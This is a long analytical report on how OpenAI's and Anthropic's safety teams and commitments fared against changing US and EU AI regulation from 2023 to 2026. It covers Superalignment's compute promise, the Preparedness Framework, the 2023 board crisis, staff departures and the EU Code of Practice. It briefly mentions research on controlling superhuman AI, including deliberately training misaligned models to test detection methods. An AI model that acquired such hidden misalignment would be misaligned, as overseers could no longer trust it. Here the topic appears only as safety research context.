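Altman may have changed his mind. He told Schatz that his fear of overregulation had grown as he "learned more about how the world works". He had also raised the danger of falling behind China in 2023, so that worry was not new when he testified before Cruz. But if licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, and AGI was now less than four years away, his own argument for it had become more urgent. A sincere change of mind would need some new reason to think that licensing would do more harm than good, perhaps that China was closer than he had believed. He told Cruz that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". Internal memos making that case before November 2024 would be strong evidence of sincerity, because they would have been written before anyone knew who would win the presidential election.

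Another possibility is that he adapted to whoever held power. At each hearing he went further in the chairman's direction than some of the other company witnesses. In 2023 he endorsed an agency that IBM opposed, and in 2025 he doubted the need for NIST standards that Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave supported. The 2026 position also fits, since by then three states had acted and the Trump administration was developing model tests. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits less well, because Democrats sponsored the bill and held power in both California and the White House, though prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Records of what OpenAI privately told Republicans and Democrats in the same month would help test this explanation, since the two accounts should differ if the company adapted to its audience.

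Or the position may have been strategic from the start, with OpenAI favoring distant federal rules for future models because such rules put little burden on it and made it look responsible. This explains the European lobbying and the letter on SB 1047 better than the other two accounts do, and it can be tested. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for legislation that would create an independent body to license advanced models. If Altman meant what he had told them in May, OpenAI should have worked to turn the framework into law. Emails and draft amendments could show whether it did, but federal lobbying disclosures list only the subjects a company lobbied on, not which side it took.

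On the public evidence, Altman's change in position seems most likely to reflect both strategy and adaptation. OpenAI has fairly consistently preferred federal rules that apply only to the largest models and leave its current products alone, while Altman has varied how much regulation he asks for depending on who is asking. The election may well have ended his public support for licensing, but it cannot explain why OpenAI was already opposing a weaker rule in August 2024.

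### What the hearings reveal about safety staff

Altman's testimony does not show how much influence OpenAI's safety teams had. Chief executives prepare Senate testimony with lawyers and policy staff, knowing that the senators may regulate their companies, and they do not have to check that their safety researchers agree.

When Altman did describe safety work, his account was favorable and incomplete. In 2023 he told senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4. In 2025 he called outside testers "a critical part" of the company's process, weeks after one of them, METR, had said publicly that it had relatively little time to test o3. At the same hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that decided whether a model was safe to release. Such a board could give safety staff authority, but Smith gave no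 example of a model it had rejected.

Altman's testimony could affect safety staff indirectly. After he asked for mandatory testing in 2023, a researcher at OpenAI who wanted more time for tests could quote him. There is no public evidence that anyone there won a dispute this way, and the company rushed its tests of GPT-4o a year after his testimony.

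## OpenAI's safety teams in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI created its best-known safety teams in the second half of 2023, then dissolved one in May 2024 and another that October. These changes all happened during the momentum period, so OpenAI is a good test of whether the prospect of regulation gave safety staff any power.

### Superalignment and the 20% promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, seven weeks after Altman first testified in the Senate. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They wanted to find out how people could control an AI system much smarter than themselves. At the time, developers relied heavily on people to rate a model's answers during training, but people cannot reliably rate work they do not understand.

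OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described a plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would use AI to help people judge difficult answers and to search models for harmful behavior. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. The team's leaders set a four-year deadline for the work.

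OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superalignment. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, so superalignment's share of the total could shrink as OpenAI used more. If the company had secured 100 units of computing time by then, the promise would have amounted to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI then used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, superalignment's share would fall from 5% in the first year to 0.6% in the fourth.

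It was also unclear who would receive the computing power. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. One person familiar with the team told Fortune that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%, or whether most of it might arrive only in the final year.

### Preparedness and the first framework

The Preparedness team was more closely tied to politics. OpenAI announced it on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. The company presented the team as part of its contribution to the summit and linked it to the voluntary commitments it had made at the White House in July. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the team's head. On 6 December he described its work to senators at a closed forum on AI, and his written *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*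 (2023) also cited the White House commitments.

OpenAI now had three main safety teams. In a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Mądry said that Safety Systems dealt with people misusing the company's products, while Superalignment focused on AI systems that might themselves do harm. His own team, Preparedness, studied what malicious people could do with AI as it improved, and how to contain it.

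On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published its first frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For example, a model that could help someone with basic training in biology create a biological threat would count as high. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or below.

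The framework also specified who would make decisions. Each month the Preparedness team would send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The group would assess each case and recommend a response, the chief executive or someone he named would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. But the chief executive had much more power than the safety staff. Leadership appointed the group's members and chair, and could decide without consulting the group, which the framework said could not "filibuster".

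The Preparedness team's findings would now reach the directors without having to go through an executive, but neither the team nor the advisory group had a veto. Only the board could overrule the chief executive, and it had just failed to remove him.

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which Brad Smith later described to senators, had a formal veto. OpenAI (2023) said in its update for the Bletchley summit that the board approved either company's decision to release a model above a certain capability, and that GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. Elon Musk's lawyers later alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a successor, without a safety review and had falsely said that it did not need one. If that is true, the chief executive could avoid even a formal veto by deciding that it did not apply.

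### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors, including Sutskever, made the decision. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft. Leike's name was not on the letter, according to Fast Company Middle East. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever and two independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

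According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Former executives and directors have since described the conflict under oath in Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission. McCauley testified that the directors worried about Altman's resistance to oversight and doubted they could trust what he told them, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Murati, the company's chief technology officer at the time, said that he told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The jury found for OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's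 Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

These accounts are compatible. The directors could have dismissed Altman because they did not trust him, without objecting to any particular model, and their defeat could still have weakened the safety staff. A board can't oversee dangerous technology if its chief executive gives it unreliable information, and McCauley said she had expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced.

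Employees' threat to leave did more to settle the dispute than anything governments were doing that month. Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit were only weeks old, and the stakes inside OpenAI were mostly commercial. The company had launched GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November, and employees were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion.

### Requests for computing power

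Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, although he did not formally leave until the following May. According to Fortune, which spoke to six people familiar with Superalignment's work, his absence left the team without anyone influential enough to win arguments over computing power.

OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between. The six people said that Superalignment never received anything close to the promised amount and that leadership routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. The team published some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one person said that the shortage had prevented more ambitious projects. Neither the company nor the two executives responded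 to Fortune.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after the board crisis, which matches Leike's public account, while one said the team had faced it from the start. The timing matters to the leverage argument. If leadership was already refusing requests in the summer of 2023, the team had little leverage even when Congress seemed most interested in regulation. If the refusals became a serious problem only that winter, the more obvious cause is the loss of the team's most powerful supporter.

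OpenAI eventually commented on the promise after five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked in July 2024 whether the company would honor it. On 1 August Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said a year earlier, but the 2023 announcement had promised the computing power to superintelligence alignment and described work on the safety of current products as additional. The new version was easier to meet because more kinds of work counted. Read literally, it also covered more computing power, because it was not limited to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI published no allocations that would let outsiders check either version.

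### The firings and departures of spring 2024

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who had also worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers, after removing sensitive material. He also said the company had earlier given him a warning for sending board members a memo about its weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Without the document and the company's personnel records, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing confidentiality as usual or punishing dissent.

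The most visible losses came in the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, after its staff had rushed through the model's safety tests in one week. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, the day after the launch, and Leike resigned soon after. According to Fortune (2024), Sutskever praised OpenAI's leaders and said he was confident that the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". On 17 May Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. That day OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and told its roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other teams.

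According to Quartz, OpenAI said other research groups would absorb the team's work. On 18 May Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike in a long post, reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They promised to continue safety research, emphasized rigorous testing, and said it was acceptable for the company's safety standards to delay its releases.

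In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes argued for placing safety researchers in the wider research division, though he thought critics had reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Lawfare published an argument that the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That goes too far, because Preparedness and Safety Systems continued. But the case for integration does not address Leike's main complaint, which was about resources, because moving researchers closer to the people who train models does not by itself give them more computing power.

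### What was left by October

On 28 May OpenAI's board announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical decisions for all the company's projects. Altman was one of its leaders, as Fortune (2024) reported, so he would help write recommendations about his own decisions. On 16 September the company said that the committee would become an independent body of the board led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and that Altman would no longer be a member. The committee would have the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

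This was the clearest formal gain for safety oversight at OpenAI in 2024, and it is evidence against a steady decline. But it gave power to directors, so safety staff would benefit only if the directors listened to them.

In July, between those two announcements, OpenAI moved Mądry from Preparedness to a research project on AI reasoning. Altman said Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, who already held safety roles, would take over the team, and the company said Mądry would still work on safety. His new subject was commercially important, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. The move may have been a promotion for him, but Preparedness lost a leader who had been able to present its work to senators.

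Researchers kept leaving through the summer. In August, Fortune (2024) listed eight, including co-founder John Schulman, in an article centered on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He was a critic with no access to current staff lists, and the total depends on whose work counts. The departures were not necessarily all protests. Schulman, who went to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to the work.

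The last team to go before the election was AGI Readiness, which advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, announced on 23 October that he was leaving and that the team would disband. He wanted to do research with fewer constraints on what he could publish, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and it moved the team's members elsewhere. Campbell testified that she looked for a role in which she could continue the work, did not see one and left. (The Mendocino Voice reports her as placing the end of Superalignment in late 2024 too, but reports published at the time put it in May.)

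By then, the need for money may plausibly have influenced how OpenAI treated its safety teams. Three weeks before Brundage's announcement, OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that let investors ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. Altman later testified that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). No public evidence shows that an investor asked OpenAI to close any safety team.

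### Losses before the federal retreat

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Regulation at the time | Business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman leave the board | Biden's executive order is less than a month old | GPT-4 Turbo has just launched and a share sale is pending |
| April 2024 | OpenAI fires Aschenbrenner and Izmailov | SB 1047 is before the California senate | GPT-4o is a month from launch |
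| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave, and Superalignment ends | SB 1047 passes the state senate and the EU gives the AI Act final approval | GPT-4o launches |
| July 2024 | Mądry leaves Preparedness | SB 1047 is before the state assembly, and the Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's order | OpenAI is developing reasoning models |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness ends | Newsom has vetoed SB 1047 and the election is two weeks away | OpenAI has just raised $6.6 billion |

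The federal retreat did not cause these losses, because Trump won on 5 November 2024, after every event in the table. Managers could have anticipated his victory by October, and perhaps by July, but that can't explain why they were refusing Superalignment's requests the previous winter. Binding rules were coming closer when Superalignment ended on 17 May 2024. Four days later, the California senate passed SB 1047, and OpenAI promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework.

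Someone who believes that regulation matters could reply that the threat of it led OpenAI to create safety teams but not to give them power. A company can easily show a minister or a senator a new team with a respected leader, and they will never see the computing budget. This explanation fits Preparedness well, because OpenAI connected the team with the White House commitments and the summit, then reserved every decision for its leadership. It fits Superalignment less well, because OpenAI announced that team 16 days before the White House commitments and justified it by a research problem its staff had already been working on. The timing alone is weak evidence that politics played any part.

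Superalignment is also a poor test of the leverage argument because its work would not have helped OpenAI comply with any of the serious American proposals. None required a company to work out how to control superintelligence. Even if managers had been certain that SB 1047 and Biden's order would bind them for years, they would have had no legal reason to give Leike more chips.

Preparedness is a fairer test case because those rules called for the kind of testing it did, and the evidence is mixed. The team outlasted Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but OpenAI rushed its work on GPT-4o and replaced its head while SB 1047 was advancing. In September, while the bill awaited Newsom's signature, the board committee gained the power to delay releases. The leverage argument would predict that timing, but senators' letters, the criticism that followed Leike's resignation and the awkwardness of Altman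 overseeing himself could equally have led to the change.

The threat of regulation may also have lost credibility well before the election. On 15 May 2024, the week Superalignment ended, a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, published its plan for AI. The senators asked for at least $32 billion a year in research spending and left most questions of regulation to committees. Business Insider reported that Altman, who had asked Congress for a licensing agency a year earlier, was by then saying he was wary of rules written by lawmakers who might not understand the technology. A manager at OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that spring that no federal statute was coming.

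Fading fear of regulation could help explain Mądry's move and the end of AGI Readiness. It is a less convincing explanation for Superalignment, because the team's shortage of computing power began months before Schumer's plan, and there was still a threat of regulation in California, where OpenAI took SB 1047 seriously enough to oppose it publicly in August. OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets from July 2023 onward would help settle this. If Superalignment's share was already small in the autumn of 2023, when the White House and the British government were both pressing for safety work, then fading fear of regulation did not cause the shortage.

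## The revocation of Executive Order 14110

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required frontier companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. If the companies had been keeping their safety commitments out of fear of the federal government, some of those commitments should have weakened after the revocation. OpenAI and Anthropic both published or revised relevant documents within three months.

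### What the order required

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defense. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, powerful general-purpose models with possible military or criminal uses. The companies had to report:

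- training runs under way or planned, and their protection against attack
- who held each model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for harmful behavior, and any steps taken to make the model safer
- very large computing clusters

Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

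The order required NIST, the federal standards institute, to write guidance on red-team tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing "real or virtual events", and a model's ability to copy itself. These provisions set no standard that a model had to meet and gave officials no power to stop a release, so a company with alarming results could comply by reporting them.

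White House officials made the order sound stricter than it was. Ben Buchanan, an adviser on AI, told the press that regulators wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar", according to Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024). The reporting rules set no safety standard for release, but a manager who heard Buchanan might have expected one to follow.

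### What was in force in January 2025

The Commerce Department first sent a mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, to companies it believed were building such models. By the order's first anniversary, companies had reported test results, training plans and computing clusters, according to *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

The requirement for regular reporting was less advanced, and was still only a proposal at the end of October 2024, less than three months before Trump took office. Under the rule, which the department proposed in September (Federal Register, 2024), companies would give notice every quarter of large training runs planned for the next six months, then answer the government's questions within 30 days.

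The rule would not have been much of a burden. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that responding would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or two months of one employee's time, and 1,000 hours each for five companies, or about half a year. The department noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so the reports would at first have dealt largely with future models.

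The reports may still have mattered more to safety staff than those hours suggest. The staff who ran a company's tests were the obvious people to describe the tests, and an executive who overruled those staff would have known that officials could ask about the results. However, the reports were confidential, and there is no public evidence that a safety team won an argument because of them.

Voluntary agreements let government testers examine models themselves, which the order's reporting rules did not. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the test results.

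### What Trump put in its place

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, where it was item (ggg) in a list of canceled Biden-era orders, according to CounselStack. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. Officials had to review all actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with that aim. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant any exemptions the rules allowed in the meantime. The new order did not require developers to test models or report results.

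It also called for an action plan within 180 days, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes the plan's main tools as deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls. The plan still included safety work, calling for federal evaluations of frontier models for national security risks and for research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

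In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

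The institute's remit became narrower and more commercial, but its testers kept working with the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. Anthropic still listed CAISI among its outside testers in July 2026. The agreements were voluntary, so companies that had cooperated only to please the Biden administration could have let them lapse. They may also have had commercial reasons to continue, because the government is a customer as well as a possible regulator.

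Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI took up some of the same tasks as Biden's. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in emphasis from AI safety to AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks. Trump's order asked companies for the model itself but let them refuse, while Biden's had required them to hand over test results but not the model. The signed order kept the May draft's plan for classified government review, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

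### The submissions of March 2025

While the White House was preparing its action plan, it asked the public for proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied in March 2025.

OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, complaining that state legislators had already introduced hundreds of bills that year. It suggested that companies that volunteered to work with a redesigned AI Safety Institute could receive protection from state rules on frontier models in return. Its main reason was competition with China, and it cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was small.

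In 2023 Altman asked senators for federal licensing and mandatory audits. In March 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state regulation, and in May Altman told the Senate that requiring prior approval would be "disastrous". This change in what OpenAI wanted from government did not alter any promise the company had made about its own models or any procedure for testing them.

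The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that companies' support for regulation declined as power shifted toward deregulation, but two of its examples place the shift before the revocation. Its main example is Altman, who it says went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within 15 months. Fifteen months after his first testimony was August 2024, when Biden was still president and OpenAI was opposing SB 1047. The institute also sees early signs of the federal change in October 2024, when Biden's national security adviser presented the government as an enabler of frontier AI companies.

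Anthropic asked for more government involvement. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up federal capacity to test powerful models for national security risks, because it expected such models as early as late 2026. It also asked for tighter restrictions on semiconductor exports, according to *Anthropic Removes Biden-Era AI Safety Commitments Amid Policy Shift*, a news summary. Its requests had changed little in substance since July 2023, when Dario Amodei asked senators for a testing regime and more money for NIST. Anthropic now put more weight on national security, an argument the new administration was likely to accept.

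The two companies responded to the same request under the same president, so expectations about federal policy can't fully explain why one asked for stronger testing and the other for relief from state rules.

### Anthropic's deleted commitments

By early March 2025 Anthropic had removed from its website several of the commitments it made at the White House in 2023. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the change. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the removed text included promises to share information with industry and government about managing AI risks, and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic appeared to have given no notice. It left up its commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images.

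Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that "this isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix, People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). He said Anthropic still followed the White House commitments.

Anthropic may have removed the promise to study discrimination for political reasons. Trump's order of 23 January had called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and such a promise could easily have attracted the administration's attention. A political motive would not explain why Anthropic also removed the promise to share information about risks, which matters more to a frontier safety team.

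Clark's explanation fits fairly well with what Anthropic later published. In its July 2026 summary of voluntary commitments, Anthropic says it shares information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and works with British and American government testers. It also says it studies discriminatory outputs. This is the company's own account, so it doesn't prove that the work was adequate, but it does show that Anthropic had not publicly abandoned either subject. Still, removing a promise from a website makes it harder for outsiders and employees to hold the company to it.

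### OpenAI's new framework

OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025 made real changes to commitments and procedures. The reasons below come from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself and the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Change | What it affected | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other company policies, rather than the framework, cover persuasion | Commitment | The framework should track only risks that meet five criteria, including severity |
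| Nuclear risks and self-replication move from regular tracking to research | Commitment | They do not yet meet the same criteria |
| OpenAI drops its promise to test fine-tuned models | Commitment | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Commitment | The behavior of other developers may change the risk |
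| Automated tests take on more of the work, with periodic expert checks | Procedure | OpenAI releases models more often |
| The Safety Advisory Group reviews a separate report on safeguards | Procedure | More capable models will need safeguards the company can rely on |

Not all the changes weakened the framework. OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as its own category rather than as part of a broader one called model autonomy. It still promised to halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group's formal power stayed much the same, since the company's leaders could still reject its recommendations. According to Obsolete, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said he was "overall happy" to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", referring to the tests of fine-tuned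 models.

The end of the federal reporting duty is a weak explanation for why OpenAI demoted persuasion and self-replication in its safety framework, although some of the timing fits. Biden's order had asked for test results on four subjects: biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and influencing events. By April 2025, OpenAI regularly tracked only the first two. It had moved self-replication to research and removed persuasion, the closest match to influencing events, from the framework. Fortune (2025) described the removal of persuasion as making mandatory testing for disinformation risks voluntary. But four days before Biden signed the order, when OpenAI had no legal duty to report on either persuasion or self-replication, it had announced that its Preparedness team would study both.

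### The clause about rivals

Critics also objected to the sentence that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements after a rival's release. Under its own conditions, the company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Outsiders could check the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met the other conditions.

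Before April 2025, a safety researcher at OpenAI who wanted a safeguard could point to the framework. Under the new clause, a manager could reply that a competitor had released a similar model without that safeguard, and the researcher would then have to argue about the competitor's model as well as OpenAI's.

The company gave competitors, not federal policy, as the reason for the clause. Its four reasons for updating the framework as a whole were stronger models, more frequent releases, a growing number of frontier developers and greater experience with such frameworks. It did not mention the revoked order among them, but this omission is weak evidence because a company might prefer not to admit that it was taking advantage of weaker oversight. Anthropic's policy is better evidence that the revocation did not prompt such clauses, because Anthropic had included a similar exception for less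 careful competitors in October 2024, before the election.

If every developer had to use comparable safeguards, OpenAI would have much less need for an exception about rivals who don't. But Biden's order did not require safeguards. Under it, a competitor could have trained a dangerous model, reported its test results to the Commerce Department and released it anyway. Trump's revocation therefore did not create the problem the clause addresses. SB 1047, with its mandatory safety protocols, would have come closer to preventing it, so Newsom's veto is a more plausible political cause than the revocation.

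### A small duty and a larger signal

In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Biden's order covered many subjects besides frontier models, but its reporting rules were far too light to fit that description. Ending them saved companies some paperwork but did not give them permission to skip a test or to launch a model that the government would otherwise have blocked.

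The revocation could have mattered more as a signal. According to the leverage argument, managers respond to the rules they expect, and a government that had started with a survey and proposed quarterly reports might have gone on to require tests. Trump ended that prospect for the time being. But managers had reason to expect the revocation before 20 January, because the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, and Trump's victory in November made repeal very likely. Any effect on safety teams should therefore have begun earlier, so comparing company texts from before and after that day is a weak test.

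The public evidence suggests that the revocation had a small effect at most. Anthropic kept asking for federal testing, and government testers kept their access to both companies' models. OpenAI weakened some of its commitments, but it cited competition as a reason for the most contested change, and the people who told the *Financial Times* about its shorter safety tests also blamed competition. Internal records could change this conclusion. If OpenAI's staff used the Commerce Department's questions to justify particular tests in 2024, and managers cut those tests after the election, the order gave the safety team more influence than its text implies. Drafts of OpenAI's new framework would also help, because a clause about rivals written before November 2024 could not have been a response to Trump's victory.

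## The EU Code of Practice and who signed it

In July 2025, six months after Trump revoked Biden's order, the European Union published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives detailed guidance on testing frontier models and managing their risks. Signing is voluntary, but the duties the Code explains are part of the AI Act and bind companies either way. The Code also covers things that give a safety team standing, including time for tests, computing power and an executive who does not run a product.

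### Contents and legal status

The European Commission appointed independent experts, who spent nine months drafting the Code with comments from companies and civil society. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of the Code's three chapters are for every provider of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for describing a model, and the copyright chapter calls for a policy on complying with EU copyright law.

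The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter.

The Code creates no binding obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. A company that signs can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code. The Commission says this involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance another way.

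### The framework and the model report

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text that matters most for safety teams. Under Measure 1.1, a company writes a framework that sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires and an estimate of when its models will reach the next tier. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models, receives an unredacted copy (Measure 1.4). At least once a year, the company must check whether it has followed the framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them. Each new version of the framework needs a changelog explaining how and why it changed (Measure 1.3).

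Under these rules, OpenAI would have found it harder to make its April 2025 revision quietly. Measure 1.3 would have required the company to explain why it dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models, and to record any earlier failure to keep it. Three months after the revision, the Code recommended much the same work, listing fine-tuning among the ways to bring out a model's full abilities during tests (Appendix 3.2).

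Measure 4.2 allows a company to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and hold it back or withdraw it if necessary. However, the company itself writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk.

The company then explains its judgment in a model report. Under Measure 7.2, it should give its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, state what would change that conclusion and describe how it decided to proceed. Under Measure 7.3, it should include test results, random samples of the model's answers and a description of the resources that the internal testers received. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on sale, though it may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest (Measure 7.7). The office does not have to approve the report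 before the launch.

The AI Office could learn a good deal about a safety team's standing from such a report. But Measure 7.2 specifically mentions only outsiders' influence on the decision, so a company could describe how it decided without mentioning that its own testers had objected. The public would learn even less, because companies publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details (Measure 10.2).

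### Responsibility, resources and outside tests

Measure 8.1 requires a company to divide responsibility for systemic risk among its board, executives and operational teams. The Code presumes that a large company has done this properly if it makes four assignments:

- a board committee or other independent body oversees risk management
- executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their work creates
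- another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors that work
- an audit chief or similar person assures the board that the system is adequate

The executive who monitors risk would not have to meet a launch date, which removes one of the main weaknesses of embedded safety teams. But the Code does not say that this executive can stop a launch, so a chief risk officer could object, explain the objection to the board and be overruled.

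Under Measure 8.2, the board must oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code sets no amounts, so it could not have settled a dispute like the one over Superalignment's 20% share of computing power. It gives alignment researchers a better argument than the American proposals did, because loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess (Appendix 1.4). The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

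Appendix 3.4 of the Code says that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and test methods, and that testers need adequate computing budgets and engineering support. Safety researchers can therefore cite an official standard when they ask for more testing time.

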